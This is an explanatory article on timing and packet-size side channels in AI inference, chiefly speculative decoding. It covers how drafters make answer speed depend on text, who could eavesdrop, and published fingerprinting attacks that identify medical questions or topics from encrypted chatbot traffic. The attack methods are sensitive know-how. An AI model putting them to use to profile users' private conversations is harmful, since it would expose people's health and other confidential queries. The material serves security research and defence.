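# Timing side channels from speculative decoding and other input-dependent speedups in AI inference

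## What is a timing side channel in AI inference?

A side channel leaks information through a system's behavior, such as its power draw, memory use or network packet sizes, rather than through its intended output. In a timing side channel, the information leaks through how long a computation takes or when its messages arrive. AI inference means running a trained model on a user's request. It has a timing side channel when its timing depends on the request or the model's answer, and someone who can read neither can still measure that timing.

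*Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (Akinsanya and Brennan, 2024) defines a side channel more exactly. A model takes an input and produces a result and some observables, such as execution time. A side channel exists if the observables separate the possible inputs into at least two groups that do not overlap. Many such separations are harmless. If a model finishes quickly on some photographs and slowly on others, an observer learns nothing of interest unless the quick photographs have something in common, such as showing benign rather than cancerous moles.

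Timing attacks on ordinary software often depend on differences of microseconds. Large language models are far slower. Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that the models often need a fraction of a second to produce a single word. Differences on that scale can remain measurable over a network.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. For example, "tokenize" may split into "token" and "ize". The model uses the user's prompt and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. It cannot start on the tenth token until it has picked the ninth, so a longer answer takes more steps.

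*D3Tree* (2026), a paper on faster generation, attributes the slowness of each step to memory bandwidth, since every new token requires a full pass over the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The processor spends most of its time waiting for those numbers to arrive from memory. Once they arrive, it can apply them to several positions in the text in nearly the same time as to one, but only if the tokens at those positions already exist. The model therefore can't write five tokens at once, but it can check five. If a faster method has guessed the next five tokens, the large model can compute its own probabilities at all five positions in a single pass and use them to check the guesses. *Greedy Multi-Path Block Verification for Faster Decoding in Speculative Sampling* (2026) states that such a pass adds almost no overhead.

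Checking several tokens takes about as long as producing one in conventional models with small batches, but this approximation is rougher elsewhere. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and in a large batch arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so every additional token adds time. In one test in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026), with 64 requests in the batch, raising the number of guessed tokens from three to eight cut a small model's speed to 0.81 of what it had been and a larger model's to 0.67. *Making Every Verified Token Count* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exception, mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Different tokens use different experts, so a pass that checks several tokens has to fetch more weights than a pass that produces one.

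Most chat services also stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it so that the user can begin reading. An eavesdropper can therefore record when each piece arrives, which may give hundreds of separate times for one answer. If the service sent the whole answer at once, the eavesdropper could measure only the total delay.

### What encryption hides

Traffic between a user and an AI service is normally encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures most websites. TLS hides the content of messages, but an observer can still see each packet's size, timing and direction, and can add up the sizes to get the total volume. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents the observer's record of a conversation, called a trace, as a list of triples (tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ),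 which give the time, size and direction of packet i.

Sizes stay visible because encryption hardly changes them. According to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), the encrypted size in modern TLS is the size of the original data plus a constant. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), states that TLS is susceptible to attacks based on the length and timing of encrypted packets, and that these attacks are particularly easy when only a small set of messages is possible. The protocol has no specific defense against them, but it leaves applications free to add padding, extra bytes that disguise the true length.

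Packet size and timing are separate signals, and the best-known attack on encrypted chatbots used only size. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, noticed that many services sent each token as it was generated, without padding, so packet sizes revealed how many characters each token had. They trained a language model to reconstruct text from these lengths. It accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and correctly inferred the topic of 53%. Padding can hide token lengths, but it doesn't hide when the packets arrive.

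The two signals mix in practice. Some speedups produce several tokens at once when the text is predictable, and a server may put all of them in one packet. The packet's size then reveals how well the speedup was working at that moment, so the speedup is still the source of the leak even when the attacker measures size instead of timing. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) exploit this in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*. They prefer sizes to arrival times because a congested network delays packets without resizing them.

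### Speedups that treat inputs differently

The two broad ways to make a model faster are to speed up every computation and to skip computation where the input seems easy. Carlini and Nasr give the example that predicting what follows "1 + 2 =" is easier than predicting what follows "log(53.5) =". A system that does less computation for the sum will answer it sooner. They compare eleven methods, three of which speed up all inputs alike.

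| Method | Does the time depend on the input? | How it saves work |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | No | Trains a small model to imitate a large one |
| Quantization | No | Stores and multiplies numbers at lower precision |
| FlashAttention | No | Arranges one costly step to suit the hardware's memory |
| Speculative decoding | Yes, tested | A small model proposes tokens and the large one checks them together |
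| SpecInfer | Yes, tested | Several small models propose a tree of possible continuations |
| Medusa | Yes, tested | Extra prediction heads on the model propose tokens |
| Lookahead decoding | Yes, tested | Guesses ahead with the help of earlier token sequences |
| Consistency language models | Yes, tested | Fine-tunes the model to guess whole blocks of tokens |
| Speculative streaming | Yes, judged from the algorithm | One model predicts several future tokens and uses them as proposals |
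| Parallel decoding | Yes, judged from the algorithm | Guesses many tokens and revises them until they stop changing |
| Mixture of Depths | Yes, judged from the algorithm | Skips layers of the network where they seem unnecessary |

"Tested" means that Carlini and Nasr ran a public implementation and confirmed the leak. Where no code was available, they reasonably inferred the leak from the design but did not measure it.

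Seven of the eight input-dependent methods are ways of guessing ahead. The eighth, Mixture of Depths, belongs to an older family called adaptive networks, which vary how much computation they use for each input. Akinsanya and Brennan sort these into networks that stop at an intermediate layer once they are confident enough (early exit), networks that omit some layers (layer skipping), and networks that try a small model before a larger one (cascades). Most adaptive networks classify images, so they produce no stream of tokens, and an observer can measure only one delay per request.

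A "no" in the table means only that the speedup adds no new dependence on the input, not that the system is safe. A quantized model still answers one question in three words and another in three pages, so the total time varies with the input.

### Who could be watching

A passive attacker only observes traffic between the user and the service. The obvious candidates are someone on the same wireless network as the user, an internet provider, or anyone who has broken into a router along the way. McDonald and Bar Or also list governments. These observers cannot read or alter the traffic, but they see complete traces. They usually interpret a trace by fingerprinting, which means recording the traces of known requests in advance and looking for a match. This requires an account with the same service and some money for queries.

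Another customer of the service can therefore learn how long different types of input take without access to anyone else's traffic. In the attack Akinsanya and Brennan describe, a customer of an application such as a hospital's image-screening tool submits images of known type and records how long each takes. Being a customer is not enough to time the victim's request, so the scenario also assumes that the attacker is on the same network as the victim and knows when the victim sends a query. Wei and colleagues consider a malicious customer who targets the provider instead, studying the service's responses to the customer's own prompts to extract the provider's data.

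The company that hosts the model can measure latency better than anyone on the network, because it can time each request at the server. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that special hardware or a contract bars the host from seeing inputs, outputs and intermediate results, but that the host can still measure latency. In their scenario, the host also supplies the model and can tamper with it before anyone uses it. This makes the host an active attacker, one who influences the system as well as observing it.

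Carlini and Nasr's active attacker is a company that sells a product, such as a research tool, built on somebody else's language model. The company writes the prompt template into which the user's text is inserted. The text stays private on the user's device, and the company cannot see the model's replies, but it can make the device send many requests that combine the same hidden text with different additions, and it can time each response. Carlini and Nasr compare this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker who cannot see a database's contents infers them from small differences in how the system responds. They acknowledge that their attack requires demanding assumptions. A company in that position could often read the user's text anyway, without needing to time responses.

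### The distinguishing game

Carlini and Nasr define a leak the way cryptographers often do, as a game that an attacker can win. The game is about a fixed property of a conversation, which can be broad ("this is about medical advice"), narrow ("the message is exactly this sentence") or in between ("the message contains the number 527"). The user flips a coin to decide whether to send a message that has the property or one that lacks it. The model streams its reply, sending message mᵢ at time tᵢ. Carlini and Nasr assume the encryption is perfect, so the attacker sees only the times t₁, …, tₙ. The attacker wins by guessing correctly, with probability greater than one half, whether the conversation has the property.

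Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of messages with the property get a reply within two seconds, against 30% of those without it. An attacker who guesses "has it" whenever the reply takes less than two seconds is right for 80% of the messages with the property and 70% of those without it, or 75% overall. That score is one half plus half the gap between 80% and 30%. In general, the best score any attacker can reach is one half plus half the largest gap that any rule for sorting traces can produce. If the times follow the same distribution in both cases, the gap is zero and even an attack that uses machine learning can do no better than chance.

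The threshold for winning the game is deliberately low. Winning 51% of the time shows that a channel exists, and would be alarming in a cipher, but an internet provider with that success rate would not learn much about a particular customer.

### Guessing rates and rare targets

Outside the game there are usually more than two possibilities, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how many. Pouryousef and colleagues identify which of six categories a prompt belongs to with 76.7% accuracy, where blind guessing would achieve about 17%. With two categories, 76.7% would be only about halfway between guessing and certainty. An attack that picks the right prompt out of 50 a quarter of the time is more than twelve times better than chance, which would give 2%. The guessing rate also depends on how common each answer is. If nine images in ten show benign moles, always guessing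 "benign" is 90% accurate without any measurement.

An average can also understate a leak, because a channel that reveals little about most inputs may identify a few of them almost with certainty. For this reason, Akinsanya and Brennan report accuracy separately for each cluster of similar times.

All these figures come from what researchers call a closed world, where the victim's request must be on a fixed list and the attacker has example traces for every entry. In an open world, the victim may ask anything, and the attacker has to pick out the few conversations that matter. This is hard when the base rate, the share of all conversations that concern the target, is low. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, 2018) illustrates the problem with the boy who cried wolf. This boy never misses a wolf, but he also raises the alarm on 20% of the days without one. If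 a wolf comes once in 46 days, he raises about nine false alarms for each true one.

Let r be the number of ordinary conversations for each target conversation. With a single target, Wang's formula for precision, the share of alarms that are correct, reduces to

precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR)

where TPR, the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of target conversations that the attacker catches, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of ordinary ones that set off an alarm. Take an attacker who catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags just 1% of everything else. With equal numbers of both, 99% of the alarms are correct. If one conversation in about ten thousand is a target, fewer than 1% are. To be right even half the time, this attacker would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

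The same arithmetic applies to real attacks. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, identified visits to monitored web pages in traffic from the anonymity network Tor with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922, when 9% of the visits were to monitored pages. If all of the classifier's wrong alarms came from visits to unmonitored pages, it flagged roughly 0.4% of those visits. If only one visit in ten thousand were to a monitored page, about 2% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

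Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify, because an experiment needs enough ordinary traffic for the rare mistakes to appear. Wang considers a test with two false alarms among 50,000 ordinary pages. The formula gives a precision of 0.9 at a thousand to one, but two events are too few to estimate the rate reliably, so he would report only that precision is at least 0.70. McDonald and Bar Or project their results to ten thousand to one from fewer than 12,000 background questions per model, and they likewise advise reading those projections conservatively.

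An attack can have low recall and still reveal a regular user's interests. People return to the same subjects, so an attacker who detects only one in ten sensitive conversations will eventually learn what those subjects are, provided the detections are nearly always correct.

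## How does speculative decoding make speed depend on the text?

In speculative decoding, a fast drafter predicts the next few tokens and the large target model checks them together. Each pass through the target yields several tokens when the predictions are good, but only one when they are bad. Some text is easier to predict, so the speed of the answer varies with its content.

### One cycle, step by step

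Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, a paper about inputs that deliberately spoil the guesses, set out the standard algorithm. It repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The drafter continues the text by k tokens, often between three and seven.
2. In a single pass, the target model computes its own next-token probabilities at each of those k positions and at the position after them.
3. Working from left to right, the target accepts proposed tokens until one fails the check. The server throws away everything after the failure, because those tokens continued a text that no longer exists.
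4. The target supplies one further token. After a rejection, this token replaces the rejected one. If all k proposals passed, it is a bonus token for the next position.

The additional token needs no extra pass because the target model has already computed the probabilities for it. Each cycle therefore yields between one and k + 1 tokens. An answer's speculation pattern is the sequence of these counts.

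The check is simplest under greedy decoding, where a model always picks its most probable next token. A proposed token passes if the target model would have picked it, so the final text is the same as the target model would have generated alone.

Chat models usually sample instead, drawing the next token at random according to its probability. Let q(v) be the probability that the drafter gave to token v, and p(v) the probability that the target gives it. The target accepts v with probability

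min(1, p(v) / q(v)).

The target always accepts a drafted token if it assigns the token at least as high a probability as the drafter did. If it assigns half the drafter's probability, it accepts the token half the time. After a rejection, the target draws a replacement from the tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the drafter did, with probabilities proportional to the difference, p(u) − q(u).

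This correction makes the output follow the target's probabilities exactly, as a small invented case shows. Suppose only three words can follow "take one tablet":

| Next word | Drafter, q | Target, p | Chance of passing if proposed | Proposed and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| twice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| nightly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The probabilities of the accepted cases add up to 0.8. In the remaining 20% of cases, the target rejects "daily" and replaces it with "twice", the only word to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the target did. "Twice" therefore appears with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the same probability the target assigns it.

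The overall chance of acceptance, 0.8, is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities. In general,

expected acceptance = Σ min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − TV(p, q),

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. Here it is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. This is the same quantity as the "largest gap" in the distinguishing game, except that it now compares two models' predictions instead of two sets of response times.

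Under sampling, acceptance depends on how closely the drafter and the target agree at that point in the text, which isn't quite the same as how predictable the text is. If both models assigned the same probabilities to the next token, the target would accept every drafted token, even where the text was hard to predict. In practice, a small drafter agrees with its target most on stock phrases and least on rare or difficult material.

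### From acceptance to speed

Suppose every proposed token passes with the same probability a, regardless of what happened to the tokens before it. The chance that the first i tokens all pass is then aⁱ, so the target accepts a + a² + … + aᵏ tokens per cycle on average. With the target's own token included, the expected yield is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

To turn this into time, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, divide the duration of a cycle, drafting plus checking, by the number of tokens it yields. Let the target's pass take 30 milliseconds and drafting add 20%, for a cycle of 36 milliseconds. With four proposed tokens per cycle, the results are:

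| Acceptance rate a | Tokens per cycle | Time per token | Time for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 8.8 ms | 1.8 s |
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 13.0 ms | 2.6 s |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 18.6 ms | 3.7 s |
| 0 | 1 | 36 ms | 7.2 s |
| No speculation | 1 | 30 ms | 6.0 s |

One answer can take almost two seconds longer than another of the same length because its text is harder to guess. When the acceptance rate is below about 0.17, drafting takes more time than it saves.

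The 20% is realistic for some drafters. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed several drafters in vLLM, a widely used open-source system for serving language models. With one request at a time, drafting took 12% to 20% of the total time for EAGLE, a drafter that reuses the target's internal state. When the drafter was a separate small model, drafting took 21% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter target and about 47% with an 8-billion-parameter target.

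The formula's weak point is its assumption that acceptance is constant and independent. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, Shavit and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to predict average latency and does so well, but its tests enforced the acceptance rates artificially. Cheng and colleagues found that acceptance with real drafters varies by position. On chat prompts, the first token from the EAGLE-3 drafter was accepted 53% of the time, while tokens deep in the draft were accepted up to 74% of the time if all earlier ones had been. For another drafter, DFlash, the rate fell from 72% to 63%.

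A side channel exists only because acceptance varies with the kind of text. If every token of every text had the same independent probability of being accepted, speculation patterns would be random noise and reveal only an answer's approximate length. With a 4-billion-parameter target model, Cheng and colleagues measured an average of 5.57 tokens per cycle on mathematics, 5.12 on code and 3.49 on open-ended chat. If cycles take equally long, the mathematics streams 1.6 times as fast as the chat.

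### Bursts and single tokens

Speed varies just as much within one answer. For example, a clinic's chatbot might reply, "As soon as possible, please call Dr Vrzalik about your test results." In this invented example, decoding is greedy, the drafter proposes four tokens, and the tokenizer splits the unusual surname into three pieces.

| Cycle | Drafter proposes | Target accepts | Target adds | Tokens |
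|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As soon as possible | all four | , | 5 |
| 2 | please call your doctor | please call | Dr | 3 |
| 3 | Smith about your test | nothing | V | 1 |
| 4 | an about your test | nothing | rz | 1 |
| 5 | ek about your test | nothing | alik | 1 |
| 6 | about your test results | all four | . | 5 |

The stock phrases arrive five tokens at a time and the surname one token at a time. The 16 tokens take six cycles of 36 milliseconds each, or 216 milliseconds, compared with 480 milliseconds without speculation.

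The way the server packs the stream determines what an eavesdropper sees. If the server sends each cycle's tokens in one packet, packets arrive every 36 milliseconds and the pattern shows up in their sizes, which are 20, 15, 2, 2, 4 and 25 characters, plus a fixed overhead. If it sends each token in its own packet, the pattern shows up in the timing. Five packets arrive almost together, then three after a pause, then three single packets with a pause before each, then another five. Padding every token to the same length would not hide the pattern in either case, because the number of tokens per cycle would still vary.

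Packet size is an imperfect measure of token count because one long word can take up more bytes than two short ones. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.747 between packet size and the number of tokens in each decoding cycle for a sample answer produced with lookahead decoding. An observer who uses arrival times instead can get the exact count from separate packets, but only if the network preserves the pauses between them.

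The eavesdropper can't read the surname from either view, and learns only that about eight easy tokens came first, then three hard ones, then five easy ones. Many sentences fit that description, although far fewer would fit a pattern hundreds of cycles long. The eavesdropper therefore needs fingerprinting to infer the content from the pattern.

### Kinds of drafter

The same sentence can produce a different pattern with a different drafter, because each kind of drafter bases its guesses on something else.

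A small separate model reads the text so far and drafts one token at a time. How many of its tokens are accepted depends on how well it imitates the target model on the subject at hand, which varies a great deal. Liu and colleagues let drafters propose up to 20 tokens at every position in answers to code-editing requests. With a 70-billion-parameter target, the small model's average yield ranged from 5.6 to 18.3 tokens across requests, excluding the most extreme 5% at each end. They suggest that the small model tracks the target closely on some requests and diverges early on others.

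Extra prediction heads are small networks attached to the target model. In Medusa, each head predicts the token at a fixed distance ahead, independently of the other heads. Independent predictions like these may not fit together. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, both "of course" and "no problem" would fit the context, but the draft may read "of problem". Draft tokens are therefore more likely to be accepted when the context largely determines the words several places ahead. Hydra, a related design, makes later predictions depend on earlier ones. In multi-token prediction (MTP), the developer trains the heads together with the main model, so the finished model comes with its own drafter.

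Feature-level drafters, chiefly the EAGLE family, take as input the target model's internal state, which holds much of the information used for its next prediction. Their acceptance rate depends on how well a small network can extrapolate that state and on whether the network's training data resembled the current request. Liu and colleagues found that the number of tokens per cycle varied less with EAGLE than with the other drafters, and was typically two to four.

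Lookahead decoding uses the target model itself instead of a separate drafter. While generating the answer, the target also produces short token sequences and stores them. When the first token of a stored sequence appears in the answer, the system proposes the rest. Acceptance depends on how often the answer repeats those sequences.

Retrieval drafters copy existing text. The simplest method, called prompt lookup or n-gram drafting, looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens in the prompt or answer and proposes the tokens that followed it. More of its proposals are accepted when the answer repeats earlier text, so it works well when a user asks for small changes to a program. Liu and colleagues found that most of its accepted runs were short but a few exceeded 15 tokens. REST, another retrieval drafter, searches a stored collection of documents or past conversations, so a fast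 stretch suggests that the answer resembles something in the collection.

Some retrieval drafters build their collection from users' requests. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* describes a method called suffix decoding, which by default keeps up to 10,000 requests in a global cache that operators can disable. NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding* describes an optional pool for n-gram drafting that all requests share in TensorRT-LLM, the company's serving software. With a shared pool, the speed of one person's answer can depend on what other people have asked.

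Jones and colleagues compared seven drafters on the same 13-billion-parameter target, Vicuna-13B, under greedy decoding. The average number of tokens per cycle was:

| Drafter | Mathematics problems | Programming | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate model | 2.38 | 2.75 | 2.44 |
| Medusa | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.11 |
| Hydra | 3.74 | 3.86 | 2.88 |
| EAGLE | 4.03 | 4.27 | 3.39 |
| EAGLE-2 | 4.97 | 5.28 | 4.08 |
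| EAGLE-3 | 5.93 | 6.36 | 5.68 |
| Prompt lookup | 1.75 | 2.09 | 2.12 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the separate model had only 68 million parameters and proposed a single chain of five tokens, while Medusa and the EAGLE drafters proposed trees of alternative continuations, from which the target keeps at most one path. The order of the tasks is still informative because it differed between drafters. News summaries were Medusa's worst task and prompt lookup's best, probably because summaries reuse words from the article. An attacker who records example traces therefore needs a system with the same drafter as the victim's.

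The yield also depends on how the target checks the draft. When sampling, Medusa and Hydra normally use a looser rule called typical acceptance, which accepts any token that has a high enough probability under the target but doesn't reproduce the target's probabilities exactly. When Jones and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to sampling, the yields of Medusa and Hydra rose slightly on all three tasks, while those of the small model and the EAGLE family fell.

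### Present use

Speculative decoding is now a standard option in serving software. vLLM's documentation lists EAGLE, MTP, separate draft models, n-gram and suffix decoding, among others. AWS's *Speculative Decoding (EAGLE3) in the vLLM Neuron Framework*, updated in June 2026, describes a version for Amazon's own AI chips. Some models, including Google's open Gemma 4, ship with a drafter (Google, *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction*).

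The most detailed public account of a live service comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, where most of Cheng's co-authors work. DeepSeek used to serve its models with a drafter that proposed only one token, because longer fixed-length drafts reduced total output when many people were using the service. Two weeks after releasing the preview of DeepSeek-V4, it switched to DSpark, which proposes up to five. At equal total output, each user of the smaller V4 model received text 60% to 85% faster. A cycle that used to yield one or two tokens can now yield one to six, so the speculation pattern can vary more. The model's successor also uses DSpark, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

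Google Research wrote in 2024 that AI Overviews in Google Search and several other products used speculative decoding. sysdesign-wiki's *A New Era of Innovation* (2026) gives a secondhand account of a Google post about drafting several possible continuations at once, and reports that the post names Gemini 3.5 Flash as a model served this way. Companies that host other developers' models also use speculative decoding. Google Cloud's *From research to production* describes serving open models with EAGLE-3 at two to three times the usual speed. Together AI advertises a drafter in *AdapTive-LeArning Speculator System (ATLAS)* that keeps adapting to its customers' workload, so traces recorded a month ago may no longer match current ones.

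### The effect of other users

All the requests in a batch wait for the same pass to finish. Kozyrakis (2026) points out in *Cadence* that one request's draft tokens can therefore delay every request in the batch, while only the requests whose draft tokens are accepted benefit. In one pass with 112 requests, speculation raised total output by 13%, but 26% of the requests ran slower than they would have without it.

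For an eavesdropper, this kind of delay stretches the pauses between cycles without changing how many tokens each cycle yields. The stretching can be severe. In the model by Kong and colleagues, the average time to complete a request is

L = C₁ / (1 − R × C₂),

where R is the number of requests per second, C₁ is the time on an idle server, and C₂ measures how much work each request adds. When R × C₂ is 0.5, requests take twice as long as on an idle server, and at 0.8 they take five times as long. The formula stops working close to saturation, where the server starts interrupting requests.

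Load also reduces the benefit of speculation, because a busy processor has little spare capacity for draft tokens that may be rejected. Measurements differ on where the benefit ends. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, EAGLE's speedup fell from 1.73 times with a single request to 1.21 times with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent and found that EAGLE-3 gave a speedup of more than 2.5 times with one request, but a net loss once batches could exceed 32. Hardware explains some of the variation. In *JS²* (2026), speculation became a net loss at smaller batch sizes on weaker processors. The best draft length also shrank as the load grew, so an operator has good reason to shorten drafts at busy times or to stop drafting altogether, which would also remove the speculation pattern.

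DSpark makes this adjustment for each request in each cycle. It estimates how likely each proposed token is to pass, ranks the tokens from all requests in the batch together, and sends the most likely ones to the target for as long as that should raise total output. On the smaller V4 model with fewer than 200 simultaneous requests, the target processed roughly four to six tokens per request in each cycle, and that number fell as traffic grew. Other users therefore affect the token counts as well as the pauses. A hard passage may have none of its draft checked because another user's text is easier to predict, and the longest possible burst is shorter when traffic is heavier.

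Batching can change the words of an answer. Rounding errors depend on how many requests the processor handles together, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the texts diverge. Liu and colleagues sent the same 500 chat prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model under greedy decoding, with speculation switched off. The answers averaged 737 tokens at a batch size of 1 and 674 at a batch size of 32. The same prompt can therefore leave a different trace each time, even when the model picks tokens without randomness.

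## What can an eavesdropper learn from speculation patterns?

An eavesdropper who knows which questions a user might ask can often tell which one the user asked. In laboratory tests on open models, the best attacks identified the right question out of 50 almost every time. Their accuracy fell to between 19% and 40% when the user phrased the question differently from the attacker's examples. Nobody appears to have reconstructed free text from speculation patterns alone.

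### Profiling and matching

Fingerprinting works here because a model tends to answer the same question in similar words, and its drafter tends to fail at the same places. Wei and colleagues checked this by sending each of 50 medical questions twice to a small model that used lookahead decoding (LADE). They compared the speculation patterns by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two patterns have the same shape. Patterns from the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, while patterns from different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, was low, so its answers varied little.

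In the attack's profiling phase, the attacker sends each candidate question to the service several times and uses the labeled traces to train a classifier, a program that sorts new examples into known groups. In the matching phase, the attacker records the victim's trace, and the classifier picks the question whose traces are most similar to the victim's.

Carlini and Nasr note that if one prompt always gets faster answers than the other, the classifier can simply average the delays and compare the result to a threshold. For their tests on open models, they used Gaussian mixture models, which describe the delays recorded for each prompt as a blend of several bell curves. The attacker then scores how much better one prompt's blend fits the victim's delays than the other's, and can reduce false alarms by accepting only the clearest matches.

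Wei and colleagues preferred a random forest, which combines the answers of 150 decision trees. Each tree classifies a trace using a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the twelfth packet was larger than 20 bytes. On the 50 questions with LADE, the random forest was 61% to 92% accurate, depending on temperature. A Gaussian mixture model was 13% to 54% accurate, and a small neural network only 10% to 22%, probably because it had too few traces to learn from. A poor result from one classifier is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

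### Two prompts, then two topics

Carlini and Nasr tested five speedups with public implementations. They ran the models behind FastChat, a popular program for serving language models, and put the simulated user on a separate machine with an encrypted connection. The attacker captured every packet but kept only the delays between them. Each request asked for 150 tokens, so the attack could not succeed just by comparing the lengths of answers.

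In the simplest test, the user asked for either "50 random numbers" or "the first 50 numbers in order". After profiling the prompts with 100 queries, the attacker told them apart almost perfectly with all five speedups. These prompts are about as easy to distinguish as any, because almost any drafter can continue "17, 18, 19" but none can reliably guess the next random number, although it may get the commas right.

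The second test was closer to real use. The user either described symptoms and asked for medical advice or asked for help with a programming task. ChatGPT then played the user for eight rounds of conversation. The attacker trained on one set of conversations and attacked another, so it could not rely on recognizing conversations it had already seen. After ten messages, it identified the topic with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the speedup, compared with 50% for guessing.

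Accuracy grew considerably with the length of the conversation. As a hypothetical example, suppose an eavesdropper can correctly identify the topic from a single reply 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. A majority vote over nine replies would then be right 90% of the time. A leak that looks minor for a single question can therefore become serious over a half-hour conversation.

However, medicine and programming are very different kinds of text. Code is much easier to draft than open-ended chat, as the DSpark tests showed, so average speed may have been enough to separate the two topics. Telling a question about the heart from one about the skin requires finer detail, and Carlini and Nasr did not attempt it on open models. They call their test "semi-open-world" because real users can talk about anything.

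### Fifty medical questions

Wei and colleagues tried to make this kind of distinction in their 2024 paper, which they have since revised. They imagine an attack on a patient using a medical chatbot that answers a fixed set of questions. The attacker records packet sizes as a stand-in for tokens per cycle. The two have a correlation of 0.747, so token counts account for a little over half of the variation in packet size (0.747² ≈ 0.56). The rest of the variation, presumably mostly due to word lengths, also helps to identify an answer.

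They ran three systems locally:

- LADE with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.
- REST, the retrieval drafter, with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and a collection of 120,000 conversations to copy from.
- BiLD, in which a small model drafts for a larger one, with TinyLlama drafting for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The attacker recorded each question between 5 and 30 times for profiling. The test used five new traces of each question, or 250 in all. The main results were:

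| What the attacker profiled | LADE | REST | BiLD | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact questions | up to 92% | up to 100% | up to 74% | 2% |
| The exact questions, all with the same opening | up to 90.8% | up to 99.6% | up to 95.2% | 2% |
| The same questions in other words | up to 18.8% | up to 40% | up to 20% | 2% |
| A separate list of common diseases | 23–25% | 35–36% | 23–25% | 6% |

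The highest figures in the first two rows come from low temperatures, where the model's output varies least between runs. The last row uses a more lenient definition of success, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

Profiling took few requests. At a temperature of 0.8, the attack on REST needed about four traces per question to reach 90% of its final accuracy, while the attacks on LADE and BiLD needed nine and 19. For 50 questions, 19 traces each is only 950 requests.

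Part of the signal came from the older token-length leak. To measure that part, Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, so that packet size revealed only the number of tokens. At low temperature, accuracy on known questions stayed at about 80% for BiLD but fell to between 40% and 50% for LADE. Token counts alone can therefore identify most of the questions with BiLD, while roughly half of LADE's best score depended on token lengths.

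A further test with the EAGLE drafter on a remote vLLM server reached 77.6% accuracy. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy for the attack on production vLLM deployments, but the scores above 90% came from the local prototypes.

### Wording or meaning?

For the second row of the table, Wei and colleagues began all 50 questions with "What are the symptoms of" to test whether the classifier was merely recognizing the form of a question, such as "what causes" or "who is at highest risk". They found that it was not, since under identical settings the shared opening barely changed the classifier's accuracy for LADE or REST and raised it from 49% to 75% for BiLD.

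The experiment does not establish their conclusion that the attack leaks the meaning of the prompt and the response. Each disease still gets an answer with its own wording, and the attacker had recorded nearly the same answer many times. A classifier that had memorized where the drafter predicts wrongly in each text would pass the test without detecting anything about its meaning.

The reworded questions separate the two explanations better. The attacker profiled the original questions, and the user then asked versions that ChatGPT had rephrased, such as "How common is autism in children?" for "How many children have Autism?" With 20 profiling traces per question and a temperature of 0.8, accuracy fell from 66% to 14% for LADE, from 100% to 40% for REST and from 49% to 20% for BiLD.

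Rephrasing a question barely changes its meaning, but it changes the words of the answer. Accuracy should have fallen only a little if the speculation pattern mainly reflected meaning, so most of what the classifier learned was evidently specific to one answer text. Accuracy was still well above 2%, perhaps because two answers about autism share technical terms and stock phrases even when their sentences differ.

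The fall probably exaggerates how much rephrasing protects a real user. A few of the new versions changed the question slightly. The one about liver spots, for example, left out urgent care. More importantly, the attacker had profiled only one wording of each question, so the classifier could not learn which features of the pattern survive a change of wording. Wei and colleagues attribute some of the errors to overfitting. A random forest may be especially fragile if it compares packets by position, because one extra phrase at the start of an answer shifts every later packet. An attacker with a larger budget could profile dozens of wordings.

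### Guessing from a public list

In the last row of the table, the attacker did not know the questions. GPT-4o generated a list of 50 diseases that people commonly ask chatbots about. The attacker profiled a question about the symptoms of each, then tried to identify the original 50 questions. Since the two sets of diseases differ, a guess counted as correct if a language model judged that the guessed disease and the real one had similar symptoms.

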